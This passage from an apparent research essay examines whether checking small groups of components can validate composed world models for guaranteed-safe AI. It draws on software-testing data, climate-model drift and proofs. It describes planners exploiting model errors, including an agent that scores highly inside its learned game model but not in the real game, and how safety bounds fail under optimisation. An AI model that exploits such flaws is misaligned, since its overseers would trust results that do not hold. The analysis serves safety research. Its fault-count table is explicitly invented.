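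Knowing which components interact would greatly reduce the number of combinations to test. If the 40 components formed a chain in which each exchanged data only with its neighbours, only 39 pairs and 35 groups of six would be connected. Hamill and Goseva-Popstojanova found that fixes mostly stayed within one branch of a NASA system, which suggests that real libraries might have some structure like this. But testing only the known connections would miss clashes between components that nobody knew were connected.

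### Where world models differ from software

Testers can often divide a program's inputs into a few ranges that the program handles the same way. This is harder when the state is continuous and the components feed back into each other. Suppose six models form a loop, and each amplifies a disturbance by a factor of 1.1. With any one model left out, the disturbance passes through the other five, grows to 1.6 times its original size and stops. With all six connected, it comes back 1.77 times as large, and after ten rounds it is about 300 times as large.

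If one model multiplied the disturbance by 0.6 instead of 1.1, the disturbance would die away, but at 0.63 it would grow. That boundary depends on the product of all six numbers, so a tester can't find it by looking at one component. A control engineer who knew about the loop would find it by multiplying the numbers together.

Small errors can also add up. Suppose each of the 40 components overstates the spare capacity of a power grid by 0.5 percent, and the composite can tolerate an error of 5 percent. Every group of up to ten components passes, but the full assembly is wrong by 20 percent. If the errors were independent and as likely to be too low as too high, they would largely cancel, typically leaving a total of about 3 percent. But components fitted to the same data, or built by people with the same habits, may well err in the same direction.

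A composed model can get probabilities wrong even when the model of each component is accurate, because the component models may omit how failures are related. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant parts each fail independently at a rate of one in *n*, both fail together at a rate of one in *n*². With *n* at 1,000, that is one in a million. But if the parts are two sensors and fog blinds both, the true rate could be close to one in 1,000.

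Bounds on small groups can also become too loose to be useful when added together. Suppose an engineer proves that each group of six has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm. Adding these bounds over all 3,838,380 groups gives 3.8, which is useless as a limit because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the total below one in 1,000, the engineer would need a bound of about one in 3.8 billion for each group, and that total still wouldn't cover harm that takes seven components.

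Omissions are worse still, because testing combinations of components can't reveal an effect that all of them leave out. If the whole library leaves out heat, as the model of the ten parts in a shared cabinet does, all 3,838,380 groups can pass. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every effect that bears on safety. Checking the components against each other can't establish that, so somebody has to compare the model with the world.

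They answer the wider worry that the world is too complex to model by pointing out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but writing it down doesn't make the assumptions any easier to check.

### The climate models that drifted

Climate scientists faced a version of this problem when they joined atmosphere models to ocean models. Atmosphere modellers had usually tested their models with sea surface temperatures fixed at observed values. Ocean modellers had driven theirs with observed winds and nudged the surface towards observed temperature and salinity. Each model could look realistic because observations constrained conditions at the sea surface.

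Many early coupled models drifted away from today's climate, even when the modellers left greenhouse gases unchanged. For example, suppose the atmosphere model draws 5 watts too much heat from each square metre of sea. The error has no visible effect while the sea temperature is held fixed. Once the ocean can respond, the extra heat loss would cool the top 50 metres by about 0.8°C in a year if nothing opposed it.

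The usual remedy was a *flux adjustment*. Modellers added or removed heat and fresh water at each place and season to keep the simulation near the observed climate. These corrections could reach tens of watts per square metre in some regions, while doubling carbon dioxide adds only about 4. Critics objected that a correction fitted to the present climate might be wrong for a warmer one. By the end of the 1990s, modellers had improved the components enough for some coupled models, such as the UK Met Office's HadCM3, to run stably without adjustment.

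This supports checking pairs, since two components were enough to produce the drift and connecting them exposed it. But interaction strength describes the fault poorly, because the drift appeared in ordinary runs and required no special combination of settings. To detect it, the modellers needed a long enough run and a record of the real climate to compare that run with.

A flux-adjusted pair of components may match observations while both components remain wrong, and it may stop matching when a third component, such as a sea ice model, changes the conditions. Two errors can also cancel without deliberate adjustment. Replacing one component with a more accurate version would then make the composite worse, which is a problem for a library whose components are supposed to improve separately.

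### A planner that searches for errors

NIST's records come mostly from people who ran into failures while using or testing software. The user of a world model for AI safety may instead be a planner that searches possible actions for the ones with the best predicted results.

Suppose one plan in a million triggers a composition fault that makes the plan look far better than it is. Someone who tries 1,000 plans, ignoring their predicted scores, has about a 0.1 percent chance of triggering the fault. A planner that scores ten million plans will trigger it about ten times and will probably choose one of those ten plans because they have the highest scores, so the fault's rarity gives almost no protection. Faults that make plans look worse than they are are less dangerous, since they only make the planner reject plans that would have worked.

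Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same problem in safety specifications as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the AI system is good at planning. The argument seems to apply equally to the world model.

In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that, in the model, stopped the monsters from ever forming a fireball. At one setting, it scored over 2,000 in the model but under 200 in the real game, which was no better than acting at random. Making the model's predictions more random made the flaw harder to exploit, and the best real score rose to about 1,100. This is strong evidence that planners and learning agents find errors in world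 models, but it isn't evidence about composition, because the researchers did not assemble the model from separately checked parts.

PoE-World comes closer. Its planner uses the model to work out which places the player can move between, then looks for the shortest route to the goal. When one of those moves turns out to be impossible in the real game, the procedure removes the false link between the two places, updates the model and plans again. Piriyakulkij and colleagues don't report how many programs it took to produce each false link.

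The optimisation argument shows that a fault's frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often a planner will encounter it. The rare faults at the end of NIST's curves therefore matter more, and failure records are most likely to miss those faults. But the argument doesn't show that faults in world models involve more components than faults in software. A planner will exploit an error in a single component as readily as one that involves several, and may find it sooner.

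A proof that covers every action available to the planner rules out violations inside the model, but the planner can still find places where the model differs from the world. Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound for this case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. With ε at 0.01 percent and 1,000 steps, that is about 90 percent. If engineers measured ε during ordinary operation, but the planner's chosen steps are ones where the model is wrong 1 percent of the time, the bound falls to 0.004 percent. The bound is therefore useful only if ε holds for the steps the planner would choose.

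### What small-group checks are good for

There are still good reasons to check small groups. Checking every pair in a library of 40 components would take about a month of computing, which is little compared with the effort of building them. The climate modellers learned of their problem by connecting two models, and Tang and colleagues found 15 new discrepancies by testing Spark with Hive. An error is also easier to understand in a pair than in an assembly of 20, and fixing it early prevents it from affecting later users of either component.

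Group checks can also help engineers who use assume-guarantee reasoning, which needs a written specification for each component. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that not every AI component has one. When a pair fails, the engineer can use the failing run to find an assumption that was never written down. If the grid model fails only when a lockdown keeps everyone at home, its specification should have included the assumption that demand follows ordinary patterns.

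Testing every pair of components is a reasonable way to screen a library, but passing those tests doesn't justify labeling the components "compatible." In the recount of Abal and colleagues' bugs, testing every pair would be certain to trigger only about 85 percent of them. If that figure applied to a library with 200 composition faults, which nobody has shown, about 30 could remain.

### Whether AI-written proofs make sampling unnecessary

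AI systems now write machine-checked proofs, and this changes the choice between proving things about small groups of components and sampling large assemblies. Formal verification used to take so much work that few teams could attempt it for a large system. Ammann says the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size, but that AI could change this. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* offers £20 million to teams working in eight-week sprints to test whether such methods can now secure industry-grade critical software.

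If an AI system can prove that a particular assembly meets its specification, the engineer doesn't need to check the components in pairs or groups of six. The proof also covers faults that involve seven components or all 40. It doesn't require a separate proof for each of the 3.8 million groups of six, because a good proof about the whole can reuse results about the parts.

The dangerous kind of composition fault can't occur if every component is sound and the composite allows exactly the behaviour that all its components allow. A sound model allows everything the real system could do and perhaps more. ARIA's theory teams aim for such models, which "soundly over approximate" the systems they describe. Every component then allows whatever really happens, so the composite does too. A proof that everything in the composite is safe therefore applies to the real system, however many components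 there are. With probabilities, the composite also has to leave open how the components' uncertainties are related, unless somebody has established that.

This works only if each component is sound in the conditions where it is used. A grid model fitted to ordinary years isn't sound during a lockdown, and Ariane 5's inertial unit had been acceptable only for Ariane 4's trajectory. Allowing for error in every component may also make it impossible to prove that any useful plan is safe, because the allowances add up. If each of the 40 components allows for an error of 0.5 percent in either direction, the composite has to allow for 20 percent.

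Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. For software, these can be fairly short. In its cybersecurity call, ARIA asks teams to prove security properties "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions". In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of translating code between languages, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. A model of a power grid in an epidemic, by contrast, would consist mostly of assumptions.

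Ammann suggests that, for scientific models, the aim of verification may have to shift from correctness to consistency. An AI system might well prove that 40 models are consistent with each other, which is what the group checks were trying to establish, but the models could still all leave out the same thing. Machine-checked proofs therefore reduce the need to sample combinations of components, but not the need to sample the world, so Ammann's plan includes monitors that compare incoming data with the model while the system runs. The founding thesis also called for a backup controller to take over when the system can't verify that the main one is safe.

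### A study that would measure interaction strength

Researchers could replace the borrowed counts with counts taken directly from composed world models. They would need a library whose components different teams had built and checked, and an independent source of correct answers, such as data withheld from the modellers or a much more detailed simulator. Without that source, researchers would find only contradictions between components and miss any error they all shared.

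The researchers should log the version of each component, its stated assumptions, the connections, the input settings and the random seed for every assembly they run. They should include successful runs so that they can calculate failure rates. For each failure, they should record the number of components needed to trigger it separately from the number of settings and the number of components that somebody had to change. They should also record whether the failure happened in an ordinary run or because a planner was searching for high scores.

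To look for the smallest failing group, researchers can start with a failing assembly of, say, 20 components and test each one in turn. They replace the component with a recording of what the real system did, much as the atmosphere modellers used observed sea temperatures. If the assembly still fails, they leave the recording in place. If it passes, they put the component back. After 20 trials, replacing any remaining component would make the assembly pass, provided that replacing more components never brings a failure back. A different order of replacement may lead to a smaller group, so the researchers should try several.

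Random failures need repeated runs. A fault that shows up 30 percent of the time will not appear in any of ten runs in about 3 percent of cases, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that the last component removed was essential. Failures caused by small errors adding up need a separate label. In the example of spare grid capacity, the smallest failing group would have 11 members, but any 11 would do, so calling it an 11-way clash would be misleading.

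The study also has to estimate how many faults nobody found. One method comes from counting wild animals. Two teams search independently, and the overlap between their findings indicates how thorough they were. If team A finds *a* faults, team B finds *b*, and *m* are the same, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Here is an invented example:

| Components needed | Team A | Team B | Found by both | Different faults found | Estimated total | Estimated undiscovered |
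|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 30 | 24 | 18 | 36 | 40 | 4 |
| 4 or more | 6 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| All, in one calculation | 36 | 29 | 19 | 46 | 55 | 9 |

Treating all the faults alike suggests that nine remain, while separating them by size suggests 24, most of which need four or more components. The estimate of 30 is very uncertain because it depends on a single shared fault. It will also be too low if both teams tend to miss the same hard cases. Planting some faults of known size and seeing how many each team finds would give a rough check.

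A small library would allow a better study. Twelve components can form only 4,095 different assemblies, so researchers could run them all, as Halin and colleagues did with JHipster, and compare the true distribution with what the two teams had found. They would need many faults to learn anything about groups larger than six, though. Even if they found 300 representative faults and none involved more than six components, the upper bound on the share that need seven or more would still be 1 percent.

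PoE-World would be a convenient place to try the method. The real game supplies the correct answers, removing a program is easy, and each model cost Piriyakulkij and colleagues about $20 in language model fees. They also suggest that ideas from software testing could help an agent explore its world model. The same runs could show how many programs are needed to produce each false link the planner finds, and whether that number differs for errors in ordinary play.
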